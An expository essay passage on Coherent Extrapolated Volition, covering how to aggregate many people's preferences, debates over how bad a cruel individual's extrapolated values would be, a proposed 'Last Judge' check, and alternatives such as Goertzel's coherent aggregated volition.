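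The simplest way to extend Armstrong's method from one person to many would be to weight everyone's preferences by intensity and add them up. But many preferences are about how other people live, and counting them could let a majority control a minority. Ignoring all such preferences would solve this, but it would also discard the wish that others have basic human rights. Armstrong suggests removing only preferences for others to suffer. Punishment could still be used to deter crime, but the wish to see wrongdoers suffer for the sake of abstract justice would not count. The boundary is hard to draw because wanting higher status is difficult to separate from wanting others to have lower status.

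A recent online debate concerns how bad a cruel person's extrapolated volition would be. The participants call this his "CEV", although only one person is involved. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that the traits people associate with evil don't impair someone's reflection so much that extrapolating his values would turn out worse than extrapolating those of a random non-human mammal or a current language model. His argument is aimed at people who would rather build American AI first than slow down and risk a Chinese AI with Xi Jinping's values. His claim is only comparative, and he allows that humans might diverge radically as they reflect.

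Critics replied that someone who enjoys cruelty might find as much richness in it as other people do in art. Others worried more about whether Putin would reflect well at all than about where his reflection would lead. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one participant suggests that people who can modify their own minds should try each change in isolation, undo it, and let their earlier selves decide whether to adopt it after studying a record of the trial. This could catch changes with terrible side effects, but a cruel person's earlier self might use it to reject compassion.

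### Checking the result

The programmers could look at the result before letting the AI act on it. Yudkowsky suggests they might appoint a broad-minded "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. One suggestion on Arbital is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers can't learn anything else from the judge and use it to adjust the outcome.

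The judge might reject a good future because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky points out that much about America in 2000 would have horrified people in 1800. Even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Ancient Greeks who inspected their own CEV might have rejected it because it lacked glorious deaths. But if they refused on principle to look, they might have missed a fault that would turn the world into paperclips.

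A judge could recognise a world full of paperclips as a failure. A result that seems appalling but isn't obviously absurd is harder to judge, because moral progress and a subtle error could look the same. Limiting the judge to a yes-or-no answer restricts her power to impose her own values, but it also gives the programmers nothing they could use to fix an error.

### Whether there is anything to compute

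The definition of CEV refers to itself, since the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated. Yudkowsky accepts that the AI can't begin by asking what a wiser Fred would mean by "wise", so it has to start with something it can already define, such as Fred with more knowledge and more time to think. It can then ask this Fred what wisdom is, make him wiser in that sense, and ask again.

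These steps might lead to a stable answer, but a different starting definition could lead to a different one. Yudkowsky admitted this in 2004 and didn't mind, provided the result was a good world to live in. That is reasonable for emergency help, where many answers would do, but less satisfactory if the result is supposed to be what humanity *really* wants, because the programmers would have decided part of the answer by choosing the starting definition.

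He limited how far the programmers could search for a definition that produces agreement. He said they should consider only a few plausible definitions, stop at one that is good enough and make no more than three attempts, because with hundreds of attempts they could keep going until they liked the outcome.

The extrapolation needn't be exact to be useful. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, without knowing how any one of them would vote. It can also sometimes help a person whose preferences are inconsistent. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital's suggestions include offering all three at once, or asking what she would want after learning that her preferences are circular. If her answer depends on how someone explains this to her, the AI can go back to offering all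 three.

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed coherent aggregated volition, an alternative that leaves out most of the extrapolation. The aim is to find a compact, consistent set of goals and beliefs that the evidence supports and that is close to those people actually have. These criteria resemble systematicity and faithfulness in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, applied to a whole population. The approach requires much less guesswork about idealised people, but would therefore preserve more of people's present prejudices. Someone would also have to decide how to measure the distance between two people's values.

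Bostrom discussed telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, or to follow CEV only where this is morally permissible. Both options require moral facts that the AI could discover. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) described CEV as a candidate for a first-best solution that might be very difficult to implement, and recommended looking for less ideal solutions that would be easier. In a later account, Yudkowsky also advised against making CEV the goal of the first superintelligence anyone builds. He argued that this AI should have a limited task, and that people could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards.
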